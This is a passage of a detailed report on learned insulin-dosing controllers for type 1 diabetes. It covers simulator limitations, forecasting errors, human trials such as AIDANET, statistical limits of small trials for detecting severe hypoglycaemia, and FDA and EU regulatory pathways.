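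Researchers can add some of these problems without changing the model of the body. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* describes a study in which Roversi and colleagues varied carbohydrate-counting errors in the UVA/Padova simulator. They could hold everything else constant, which is very difficult in people. Exercise and illness are harder to add because they require equations for how the body's response changes.

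### Why a learned policy may suffer more than PID

Any controller can fail when its model of the patient is wrong. Training a learned policy also searches for whatever doses score best in the simulator, so if the equations make an overdose look harmless, the policy tends to learn to give it. A PID controller has only three gains to tune, so it is much less able to exploit such an error.

When simulated patients eat at regular times, a policy can learn to anticipate their meals. Zhao's policy learned to give one simulated adolescent insulin before breakfast, which would be dangerous for a person who slept late. A PID controller responds to glucose and can't learn to anticipate breakfast.

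Training on a simulated patient whose responses never vary also does little to reward a safety margin. If a dinner bolus always brings glucose down to exactly 80 mg/dL in training, a smaller bolus may only lower the reward. In a real person whose response changes from night to night, the larger bolus would sometimes cause hypoglycemia.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether model error harms learned policies more than conventional controllers such as PID. In the offline-learning study on simglucose, TD3-BC kept its advantage over PID when researchers added sensor errors, irregular meals and wrong carbohydrate estimates. But they didn't change how the simulated patients responded to insulin, which is where model error matters most.

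### When insulin acts 30% more strongly

The person from the earlier examples has a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit. A policy trained on a simulated copy of this person gives 6 units for a 60 g meal. The food raises glucose by 300 mg/dL and the insulin lowers it by the same amount.

Now suppose that the person's insulin sensitivity is 30% above the training value. Each unit lowers glucose by 65 mg/dL instead of 50. If glucose was 120 mg/dL before the meal, it would eventually settle at

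120 + 300 − (6 × 65) = 30 mg/dL.

The correct bolus would have been 300 / 65 = 4.6 units. The error grows with meal size because larger meals need larger boluses. After a 20 g snack with 2 units, glucose would settle at 90 mg/dL, which is safe.

The person also needs less basal insulin, about 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 units an hour. Stopping the pump for an hour would therefore raise glucose by about 0.77 × 65 = 50 mg/dL. The controller would have to stop it for at least 48 minutes to bring the final level back to 70 mg/dL.

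PID would make the same initial mistake if it used the same bolus calculator, but it would do better overnight. Suppose the learned policy sets basal insulin only from recent glucose readings, giving 1 unit an hour at 100 mg/dL and 0.01 units an hour less for each mg/dL below that. It would reach the required 0.77 units an hour only when glucose had fallen to 77 mg/dL, and glucose would then stay there.

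PID's integral term keeps reducing the basal rate while glucose is below target. With the gain from the earlier lunch example, it takes about an hour and a half at 20 mg/dL below target to remove the extra 0.23 units per hour. Glucose can then return to 100 mg/dL.

A learned policy could make the same adjustment if its inputs included enough past insulin doses and glucose readings and its training patients varied in sensitivity. If sensitivity never changes during training, learning to adjust for it earns no extra reward.

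### Accurate forecasts that lead to bad doses

A more accurate glucose forecast doesn't necessarily lead to better control. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) compared two forecasters in 10 simulated adults from simglucose. One was a neural network trained on each patient's simulated data. The other, from the open-source insulin delivery system Loop, used separate rules for the effects of insulin and carbohydrate.

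The researchers first measured forecast errors on data from a standard basal-bolus rule. They then used each forecaster to choose the meal boluses, while basal insulin stayed fixed. After each meal, the program generated 50 random bolus sizes, forecast the next four hours for each one and gave the bolus with the lowest predicted risk.

| Result in 10 simulated adults | Neural network | Loop forecaster |
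|---|---|---|
| 30-minute error on basal-bolus data | 11.6 mg/dL | 18.5 mg/dL |
| 4-hour error on the boluses considered | 54.1 mg/dL | 49.9 mg/dL |
| Median time in range when choosing boluses | 77.1% | 86.2% |

The neural network was much more accurate on the standard data, but its simulated patients spent about two fewer hours a day in range and had more hypoglycaemia. The network's four-hour error was 22.7 mg/dL for combinations of carbohydrate and insulin like those in its training data and 62.8 mg/dL for other combinations, while Loop's error hardly changed.

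The cause is that people usually take insulin in proportion to the carbohydrate they eat. Suppose a forecaster predicts the eventual change in glucose as

change = a · carbohydrate − b · insulin,

and every meal in the data comes with 1 unit per 10 g. For the person in the worked example, a is 5 mg/dL per gram and b is 50 mg/dL per unit. A 60 g meal with 6 units then gives 5 × 60 − 50 × 6 = 0.

Setting both a and b to zero also predicts no change, and so does setting a to −1 and b to −10. All three forecasters fit the data equally well, although the second ignores insulin and the third predicts that it raises glucose. If the controller considers giving 12 units for the same meal, the second forecaster still predicts no change and the third predicts a rise of 60 mg/dL, when glucose would actually fall by 300 mg/dL.

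Lee and colleagues found that their neural network underestimated the separate effects of insulin and carbohydrate and sometimes reversed them. Insulin and carbohydrate are strongly linked in the real OhioT1DM records, so a forecaster trained on those records could make similar mistakes.

A useful check is to enter insulin without food into the forecaster, then food without insulin, and see whether predicted glucose moves in the right direction by a realistic amount. Lee and colleagues expect neural networks to outperform hand-written rules eventually, if researchers train and select them for this purpose.

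### Training on more varied patients

One remedy is to vary the simulated patients during training, as in domain randomisation. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* used simulated patients whose insulin sensitivity varied by 30% over the day. Meal times and sizes also varied, and carbohydrate estimates ranged from 70% to 110% of the true amount. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* also changed the absorption of food and insulin by up to 30% after each meal.

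These variations make a simulated patient more realistic than a fixed one, but a policy can learn a smooth daily wave in insulin sensitivity because the pattern is regular. Learning it doesn't prepare the policy for an unexpected change after exercise or during an illness.

In the worked example, a policy trained to be safe at 30% higher sensitivity would give 4.6 units for the 60 g meal. Glucose would then settle about 70 mg/dL too high at normal sensitivity and almost 140 mg/dL too high at 30% lower sensitivity. The policy can avoid this trade-off only if it can estimate the person's current sensitivity from recent data.

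Varying a simulator's parameters also can't make up for a mechanism the simulator lacks. Changing how fast carbohydrate is absorbed may imitate some effects of fat, but no setting of the usual parameters reproduces the low readings that occur when someone lies on their sensor. Researchers have to add that fault separately.

### Replaying a person's own data

Replay methods fit a model to someone's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then simulate the same period with different doses. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes one such tool, ReplayBG. ReplayBG uses a physiological model, so separate effects for insulin and carbohydrate are built in.

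Replay keeps the person's real meal pattern and can include unusual days that a standard simulator would never generate. But errors in the records can distort the fitted parameters. Suppose someone takes 2 units of insulin to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, then eats an unrecorded 10 g snack that raises it by 50. Glucose falls by only 50, so the fitted effect of each unit may be 25 mg/dL instead of 50. In the replay, 4 units would then seem to be the right dose for a 100 mg/dL drop, but without the snack, that dose would lower the real person's glucose by 200 mg/dL.

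A replay also assumes that the person would have behaved the same way after a different dose. If the new dose caused low blood sugar, the person would probably eat sugar that the recorded meals don't include. Replay is therefore less reliable the more a policy's dosing differs from the recorded treatment.

### Personal digital twins

Digital twins go further than replay because researchers keep updating them with the person's new data. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* favours hybrid twins, which combine physiological equations with machine learning, but notes that no standard tests exist for comparing them in diabetes.

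*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* presents a simulated population with an exercise model, built from data on 20 people with type 1 diabetes. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the developers checked it by creating a simulated twin of each of those 20 people and comparing the twins' time in the target glucose range with that of the real people. Including exercise is an improvement, but a test on new people would be stronger.

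*Forecasting accuracy is not enough* proposes testing whether a neural twin responds plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrate before using it to compare treatments. This test would catch the reversed effects that Lee and colleagues found. But a twin can pass it and still overestimate or underestimate how strongly a particular person responds.

The most direct human evidence comes from a six-month University of Virginia trial that used a digital twin of each participant to adjust their automated insulin delivery every two weeks. Participants could also use the twin to test different ways of managing their glucose. Their time in range rose from 72% to 77%, and their HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

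These results suggest that twins can help people who already use automated insulin delivery. They don't show how accurately the twins predicted each person's glucose, since the participants may also have learned from using the simulations. The task was also easier than training a new policy in a simulator, because the twins helped adjust an existing controller every two weeks, and real data could reveal a poor adjustment before the next one.

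## What has happened when learned controllers were tested in people?

No published trial appears to have let a reinforcement learning policy control all insulin delivery for someone with type 1 diabetes at home without supervision. In people, reinforcement learning has been used for smaller tasks, such as choosing one kind of bolus or recommending doses. Neural networks have set insulin doses at home, but they were trained to copy an existing controller, not to find a dosing rule by trial and error.

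### A network that copies MPC

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas is a neural network that imitates the University of Virginia's own MPC algorithm. To train a network like this, researchers record the algorithm's inputs and doses in many situations, then adjust the network until it gives nearly the same doses. This training has no reward, so the network doesn't learn from how a dose affects glucose. If the MPC algorithm gives too much insulin after lunch, an accurate copy will too.

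*Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of a trial registry record, describes a randomised crossover trial in 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who already used Control-IQ. Each was to spend 18 hours on the neural network and 18 on the original MPC algorithm, supervised in a hotel, with the same meals and activities each time. The main outcome was time in range, but the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse than the original algorithm. The record lists the trial as completed but contains no results for glucose or adverse events.

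A later version of the network is small enough to run on existing devices. It needs 11 Kb of storage instead of about 3,500 Kb, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic boluses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

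For someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an extra 0.032 units would lower glucose by 1.6 mg/dL. If the network gave this much extra every five minutes for an hour, the total would be 0.38 units, enough to lower glucose by 19 mg/dL. But about three of the 288 doses each day would differ by more than 0.032 units, and the review doesn't report how much more. A retrospective comparison also can't show how errors build up when the network's doses affect its later glucose readings.

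### At home without meal boluses

The smaller network is part of the university's AIDANET system (Automated Insulin Delivery Adaptive NETwork), which can run as a hybrid or a fully closed loop. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a conference report, describes two other data-driven parts. One gives insulin automatically when it detects glucose patterns that look like a meal. The other adjusts dosing to the user's recent glucose responses. AIDANET also keeps the core safety protections of earlier algorithms.

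*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a randomised crossover pilot in which six adults with type 1 diabetes went about their daily lives using AIDANET for seven days and their usual commercial hybrid systems for another seven.

| Mean in six adults | Usual hybrid system | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 168 mg/dL | 161 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 63.3% | 66.4% |
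| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

There were no serious adverse events. Time below range was well under the 4% limit with both systems, but it rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day with AIDANET. With only six people, the increase could easily be due to chance.

The AIDANET week included some meal announcements. Participants counted carbohydrates on one day and used a simplified "easy bolus" on another. Time in range was 57.1% on the carbohydrate-counting day and 67.7% when AIDANET ran without announcements. It would be surprising if counting carbohydrates made control worse, and one day of data from six people is too little to show that it did.

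*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, FCL@Home, which included 34 people with type 1 diabetes at three sites. Close Concerns summarises a talk about the trial. After a supervised five-day training phase in a hotel, the researchers compared a week of AIDANET without meal boluses with a week on the participants' usual hybrid systems. They tested whether mean glucose was at most 10 mg/dL higher with AIDANET, and AIDANET passed the test.

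People whose HbA1c was 8% or higher at the start improved most, and AIDANET did better than the usual systems overnight. Close Concerns also reports that adults' time in range rose from about 53% to 76% "in some analyses". That gain is so large that it may apply only to a subgroup. The summary omits time below range and adverse event counts, so readers can learn little from it about the main danger, low blood sugar.

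An earlier conference abstract on this research was titled *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*. The main test supports a weaker conclusion than that title, that average glucose was not much worse without meal boluses. The result is still useful evidence that a neural network can help set insulin doses at home when the user does nothing at meals. As in the hotel trial, though, the network had learned by imitation.

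### A bolus module trained by reinforcement learning

The University of Virginia has also used reinforcement learning to train AIDANET's bolus priming system, which automatically gives insulin for meals. The new version, BPS_RL, looks for patterns in three days of glucose and insulin data, while the older version uses the last 30 minutes of data.

Syfrah (2024), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, describes a randomised crossover trial planned for 16 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each person would use AIDANET in two hotel sessions, one with the new module and one without it. Each session would run from 6 p.m. to noon the next day and include dinner and breakfast. The primary outcome is time in range. Because the rest of AIDANET stays the same, any difference between the sessions should come from the new module or from chance.

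Participants in the trial must have used automated insulin delivery in the previous three months and have a companion who lives with them or within about 30 minutes and knows what to do in an emergency. The trial excludes anyone who, in the past year, has had ketoacidosis or a severe low with a seizure or loss of consciousness. These safety rules are sensible for a first test, but they exclude some of the people at highest risk.

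The University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) reports that simulation helped the team get the FDA's permission for the trial. The announcement calls this "FDA approval", but the permission covers the study, not a product. It also describes a final week in which participants use the new module at home under remote monitoring.

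That home week is harder to interpret than the hotel sessions. In the plan in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control*, everyone uses standard AIDANET at home first and the new module last, so any improvement could come partly from participants getting used to the equipment. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry gives half the participants a different order, so the two versions are inconsistent.

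CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control* listed the trial as still recruiting in May 2025 and due to end on 31 July 2025. The old registry entry doesn't show whether the trial finished. As of December 2026, the researchers appear to have published no results for this module, including time in range, time below range or adverse events.

Even with good results, relying on habit would still be a risk. Three days of data contain only about three breakfasts, so the history will be misleading every Saturday morning for someone who eats later on Saturdays than on weekdays. Hotel sessions with a planned dinner and breakfast would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

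The university has planned a longer trial, AIDANET AI. *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming Added to an Existing Fully Automated* lists 50 planned participants, with four weeks on the new system, two on standard AIDANET and two on a hybrid closed loop. In April 2026 the trial had not begun recruiting, and it was due to end in April 2027. Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes* says the module learns meal patterns but doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so this may not be the module used in the hotel trial.

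### Advice for fatty meals and exercise

Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues at McGill University (2024) tested reinforcement learning as a source of advice for people with type 1 diabetes in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*. They used it to adjust insulin doses for high-fat meals, which need more insulin than their carbohydrate content suggests, and for meals followed by aerobic exercise, which need less. Both adjustments vary between people, so a fixed rule works badly for some.

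Suppose someone normally takes 6 units of insulin for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. That person might need 7.5 units if the meal is high in fat and only 4 before a long run, while someone else might need 6.5 and 5. (These figures are invented.) A learning program can start with a cautious adjustment and change it based on how glucose responded.

This is a much smaller problem than controlling a pump, because the program adjusts the dose for particular meals, which may come only a few times a week, instead of choosing a dose every five minutes. The paper calls the system decision support and the study a proof of concept, so the study isn't evidence that a learned policy can safely run a pump by itself. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, also treats such systems as emerging research tools and not as an established part of automated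 insulin delivery.

### Type 2 diabetes in hospital

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports clearer results, but in a very different setting. Its trial tested a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In 16 patients, average daily glucose from finger-prick tests fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis.

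The policy learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment. One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change, and the policy was then trained on those predictions. The training also rewarded agreement with clinicians' doses, to keep the policy's doses within a reasonable range. On held-out records from the same source, the glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL, so the simulated patients only roughly matched real ones.

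Before the trial, the researchers compared the system with 15 physicians on the records of 40 patients. Measured against reference doses set by an expert panel, the system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The result is encouraging, but it measures agreement with experts, not how the doses would have affected glucose.

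The trial had no comparison group. Glucose often improves in hospital anyway, because staff supervise treatment and patients eat regular meals, so reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole fall of 45 mg/dL. People with type 2 diabetes are also less vulnerable to a dosing error than people with type 1.

### How this compares with the simulation papers

The simulation papers give reinforcement learning much more control over insulin than anyone has tested in people. G2P2C and the policies by Zhao and colleagues control all the insulin. In the Virginia trial, reinforcement learning affects only the automatic meal boluses, and the rest of AIDANET handles all other insulin delivery.

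The closest simulated equivalent is the bolus policy by Ahmad and colleagues. When meals were unannounced, the median simulated patient's glucose fell to 43 mg/dL, so limiting the learned part to boluses doesn't remove the danger of low glucose.

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review of algorithms that need no meal announcements, describes two reinforcement learning systems, a controller tested on virtual patients and a bolus calculator like Ahmad's. Researchers have good reasons to move to human testing in small steps, but a successful trial of a bolus module would provide little evidence about a policy that sets every dose. Such a policy would also have to handle nights, exercise and falling glucose, which AIDANET handles with its other parts.

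### What small trials can and can't show about severe lows

Severe lows, in which the person needs someone else's help, are rare with automated insulin delivery. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month randomised trial, reports 1.82 per 100 person-years among people using Medtronic's MiniMed 670G or 770G, equivalent to about one every 55 years for the average person.

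If severe lows occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing at least one in a trial is

1 − e^(−rate × time).

In the Virginia trial, 16 people would use the learned module for 18 hours each in the hotel, or 12 person-days. A week at home would add 112. The total of 124 person-days is 0.34 person-years. At the ordinary rate, the chance of a severe low is

1 − e^(−0.0182 × 0.34) = 0.6%.

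Even if the module were dangerous enough to make severe hypoglycaemia ten times as common, the trial would still have a 94% chance of recording no cases. The table gives the same calculation for the other type 1 trials of AIDANET and its network.

| Trial | Person-days on the learned part | Chance of a severe low at the ordinary rate | Chance at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | 11 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
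| AIDANET pilot in six adults | 42 | 0.2% | 2% |
| FCL@Home, home week only | 238 | 1.2% | 11% |
| BPS_RL, hotel and home (planned) | 124 | 0.6% | 6% |
| AIDANET AI (planned) | 1,400 | 7% | 50% |

These chances are probably too high, because the hotel trials exclude people with recent severe lows, and staff can give sugar before a low becomes severe. These precautions protect participants but also hide some of the controller's errors. Reports should therefore include how often staff gave sugar or overrode the system, as well as the number of severe lows.

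When a trial has no severe lows, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the person-years of follow-up. For 0.34 person-years, the limit is almost nine severe lows per person per year, nearly 500 times the rate in the MiniMed trial. A result of "no severe hypoglycaemia" would therefore offer almost no reassurance.

Small trials are much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. In the Virginia trial's hotel sessions alone, 16 people would each eat one dinner with the learned module. If the module gave a clearly excessive bolus at one dinner in ten, the chance of seeing at least one would be 81%, compared with 15% if it did so at one dinner in 100. A short trial can also reveal lost connections between devices and software faults that appear within hours.

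Time in range is easier to measure, because every participant contributes readings throughout the session. But if the difference between a person's two sessions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average difference across 16 people would still have a margin of error of about 8 points. That is more than most of the gains that learned controllers achieved over PID or MPC in simulation.

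Time below range is less precise because a single episode can dominate it. In an 18-hour session, one low lasting 43 minutes is enough to reach the 4% limit. If all 16 people together spent 0.29% of their sessions below 54 mg/dL, the rate seen with Control-IQ at home, the total would be about 50 minutes, and one person's bad night could double it.

Larger trials have the same problem with severe lows. In the six-month Control-IQ trial, 112 people used the system for a total of about 56 person-years, and none had a severe low. If the true rate had been 1.82 per 100 person-years, there would still have been about a 36% chance of seeing none. To bring the upper confidence limit down to that rate, a trial would need about 165 person-years without a severe low, or 330 people for six months.

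Showing that a new controller doubles the rate would take far more data. A standard approximation gives about 1,250 person-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1.82 to 3.64 per 100 person-years. That means following 2,500 people on the new controller and 2,500 on the old one for six months each.

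## What would a learned controller have to show to be approved?

In the United States, a learned controller would go through the same four steps as other insulin algorithms: simulation, permission for a human study, a pivotal trial (the main study of safety and effectiveness) and clearance. The federal regulation for these algorithms covers any software that calculates doses and commands a pump, so it applies to neural networks as well as to PID and MPC.

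### What simulation has to show

The 2008 acceptance let the UVA/Padova developers use simulation in place of animal trials. A company that wants to use a simulator for another purpose has to justify the model for that purpose. The FDA's current recommendations are in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which is final guidance but isn't legally binding.

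The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning how the simulation will contribute to the answer, and assesses the model risk. The risk is higher when the decision relies heavily on the simulation and when a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains that this approach extends a 2018 engineering standard. The guidance covers mechanistic models such as UVA/Padova but not standalone data-driven models, as Pathmanathan told device companies in a webinar. A glucose predictor learned entirely from records, like the one in GUIDE, would therefore need a different justification.

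The same simulator can serve three quite different purposes for a learned policy.

| Question | Evidence the simulator would need |
|---|---|
| Is the policy safe enough for a short, supervised human study? | Realistic glucose after ordinary meals and doses, in a varied cohort |
| Which doses should the policy learn to give? | Realistic glucose after unusual doses, over many days and at low glucose |
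| How much low glucose will the policy cause at home? | Correct predictions of time below 54 mg/dL, made before a trial |

The FDA's 2008 acceptance concerned the first question, and only for single meals, and it provides little support for the third. In the matching test described earlier, real adults spent 1.6 times as long below 70 mg/dL as their simulated matches in the 2008 version. If the same ratio held for a policy that kept simulated patients below 70 mg/dL for 3% of the time, real users would spend 4.8% of the time below that level, which is above the 4% target.

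Training and scoring a policy on the same model makes this worse, because the score doesn't reveal any errors in the model that the policy has learned to exploit.

A controller trained on a poor simulator can still be approved. If a company tests the finished policy thoroughly in people, approval no longer depends much on the simulator. Simulation matters most before the first human study, when there may be little other evidence.

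Balmus and colleagues distinguish retrospective simulations, which reproduce known results, from prospective ones, which come before the results. Predicting a policy's glucose lows before a trial would be much stronger evidence than matching another old trial. The FDA's guidance also covers qualifying development tools, according to its National Library of Medicine catalogue entry, so a simulator's developers could seek qualification for a specific use, such as scoring learned policies.

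### From a human study to clearance

Part 812 of the federal device regulations requires a company to get an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics committee before it starts a human study with significant risk. The exemption application has to report all earlier laboratory, animal and clinical tests of the device. A sensible first study would be short and supervised, like the University of Virginia's hotel trial of its learned bolus module.

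The pivotal trial then has to show how the controller performs in its intended users. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) set the rules for this by adding section 862.1356 to Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An interoperable controller is software that can work with compatible sensors and pumps from different manufacturers.

The FDA created this category for Control-IQ. Tandem applied in July 2019 through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no suitable predecessor on the market, and the FDA granted the request that December. Later controllers can use the shorter 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

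The FDA still uses this category. It cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm under it in December 2025, about six months after receiving the application, according to the clearance letter. In February 2026, it cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose algorithm (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

A learned policy could use the 510(k) route if the company showed that the policy was as safe and effective as an existing controller and raised no different kinds of safety questions. A policy that kept learning after sale might well raise such questions. If the FDA found that the policy was not substantially equivalent to the existing controller, the company would need to submit a new De Novo request or seek premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices.

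### The special controls

Section 862.1356 puts these controllers in class II, the middle risk class, provided they meet special controls. The clinical data must represent the intended users and realistic conditions of use. If a controller is meant for several types of insulin, the company needs data for each or a clinical reason for leaving some out. The label must warn against use in children unless data or other information shows that the controller is safe for them, so a policy tested only in adults could not automatically be sold for children.

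The FDA can also require data collection after the controller goes on sale, to watch for rare harms. This matters for severe lows, which even a six-month trial may miss. At the rate of 1.82 per 100 person-years mentioned earlier, 10,000 people using a controller for a year would have about 182 severe lows. A doubling to 364 would be obvious if users reported them all, but many users probably wouldn't report theirs.

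Several controls deal with faults. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the pump or sensor, and when contact returns. Suppose it commands a 2-unit bolus and the pump delivers it, but the confirmation is lost. Repeating the command would give 2 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL in the person from the earlier examples. If the pump delivered nothing but the controller recorded the bolus as delivered, it would overestimate insulin on board by 2 units. Training in simglucose doesn't expose a policy to either fault.

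The controller must also stay safe when it receives data outside the specified limits. Missing readings can be just as troublesome, as they were for TD3-BC in the offline-learning study's simulations.

A company seeking approval has to identify each hazard, control it and show that every control works in the final design. The FDA's regulation sets no maximum dose or minimum time in range. G2P2C can output up to 25 units in five minutes, so it would almost certainly need a much lower cap and a limit on total insulin over several hours. A runtime safety layer helps because engineers can test a simple dose limit separately from the neural network.

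The controller must also record its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connection problems. To explain an overdose by a learned policy, investigators may also need the network's inputs and the exact version of the policy that chose the dose.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy has fixed network weights, so the same inputs always lead to the same dose. It can still adapt to its user if those inputs include personal data, such as total daily insulin or several days of glucose readings. A policy that keeps learning changes its weights for each user, so the same inputs may lead to different doses in two people, or in one person from month to month.

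A pivotal trial can test a frozen policy directly. If the policy keeps learning, the trial tests the learning procedure, and only for the length of the trial, so a six-month trial provides no direct evidence about what the policy will have learned after three years.

The policy could also learn from a temporary fault. Suppose half of someone's insulin leaks out around the infusion set for two days. A 6-unit bolus for a 60 g meal then works like 3 units, and the policy gradually raises the dose to 9. When the person changes the set, all 9 units reach the body, and glucose ends up 150 mg/dL lower than it would with the correct 6 units. ABBA's limit of twice the starting value would allow this increase, since 9 units is one and a half times the original dose.

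### Retraining under a change control plan

A company may want to improve a frozen policy with new data. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. The FDA can instead review certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, a power Congress granted it in 2022.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) adds that the FDA wants only a limited number of changes in a plan. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised plans for devices on the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes.

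A hypothetical company's frozen policy is cleared for adults who announce their meals. The company wants to retrain the policy twice a year on its users' records.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | New network weights twice a year, with the same inputs and dose limits. Staff check each version before releasing it to all users. |
| Modification protocol | Separate people's records for training and testing. A four-week release to 500 volunteers, in whom time below 54 mg/dL may rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. Otherwise the old version returns. |
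| Impact assessment | The main benefit is less high glucose after dinner. The main risk is too much insulin overnight, which the unchanged safety layer should limit. |

The staged release is necessary because old records don't show what an untried dose would have done. The release would measure average time below 54 mg/dL quite precisely. If the change in that time varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the margin of error on the average change for 500 people would be about 0.04 points.

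Four weeks in 500 people would reveal much less about severe lows, because it amounts to only about 38 person-years. At the ordinary rate, the chance of seeing no severe lows would be 50%, and it would still be 25% if the new version doubled the rate. The company would therefore have to keep monitoring after the full release.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that changes under the plan must stay within the device's intended use, and that any change failing the plan's criteria needs a new submission. Extending this policy to children would change who it is for. Removing the need for meal announcements would turn a hybrid system into a fully closed loop, which would probably need a new submission too.

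A policy that learns separately in each user is harder to fit into such a plan. According to Mondaq, the plan should specify whether updates are automatic or manual and whether they are global or local, so local learning is at least a possibility under the guidance. But software would then have to decide whether each person's update was safe, using only that person's data. Someone who spends 0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dL has about half an hour of such readings a week, possibly from a single episode, so one bad or lucky night could determine whether the update passed.

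### The European Union

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) names closed-loop systems as an example of class III, the highest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the device before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety. The AI Act (2024/1689) treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for data, documentation and human oversight. As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new AI Act assessment for changes its provider defined and documented in advance. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the notified body may still have to approve the change under the device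 regulation.

### The 2026 standard for a fully closed loop

None of these rules sets a glucose standard for a fully closed loop. In October 2026, a group led by Brynn Marks of Breakthrough T1D proposed one in *Roadmap to fully closing the loop to optimize health in type 1 diabetes*, which updates roadmaps from 2009 and 2015. The new roadmap is a voluntary consensus, so the FDA doesn't have to apply it. Bellini summarises the classes.

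| Class | Time at 70–140 mg/dL | Time below 54 mg/dL | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | Under 1% | No |
| 2 | Over 70% | Under 1% | No |
| 1 | Over 90% | Under 1% | No |
| 1a | Over 90% | Under 1% | Yes |

The class 3 threshold is roughly equivalent to spending 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The people who used MiniMed Vivera without announcing meals slightly exceeded 70%, so the system might have narrowly reached class 3 in that well-controlled group. Most simulation studies of learned controllers report only time in this wider range, so placing a policy in a class would require recalculating the results.

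Bellini describes the rule against mandatory meal announcements but no separate meal test. According to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), the consensus accepts that some people may still want to give themselves a meal bolus. A trial would therefore have to report how often participants did so, because manual boluses could make a controller look better than it is.

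The exercise test requires 30 minutes of moderate activity with no time below 54 mg/dL. It starts with glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL, at least two hours after the person last ate carbohydrate. Marks considers the test somewhat aspirational, so only class 1a requires it, according to HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026).

Someone who starts at 80 mg/dL has only 26 mg/dL to spare, and stopping basal insulin works too slowly to help much within half an hour. For a controller that uses only insulin, passing therefore depends mostly on how much insulin it gave beforehand.

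The consensus gives equal weight to what users report. Trials must enrol representative participants. Those who start with high diabetes distress or poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, and the others must not get worse.

Common simulators can represent only some of these requirements.

| Requirement | simglucose | Other simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–140 mg/dL without meal announcements | Yes, for simple carbohydrate meals | The 2017 UVA/Padova version adds daily changes in insulin sensitivity |
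| Time below 54 mg/dL | Yes, but its lows are unreliable | The 2013 version adds glucagon and stronger insulin action, but its lows last too long |
| Exercise test | No | Simulators from Oregon and from Kwon and colleagues include exercise |
| Distress and quality of life | No | No |

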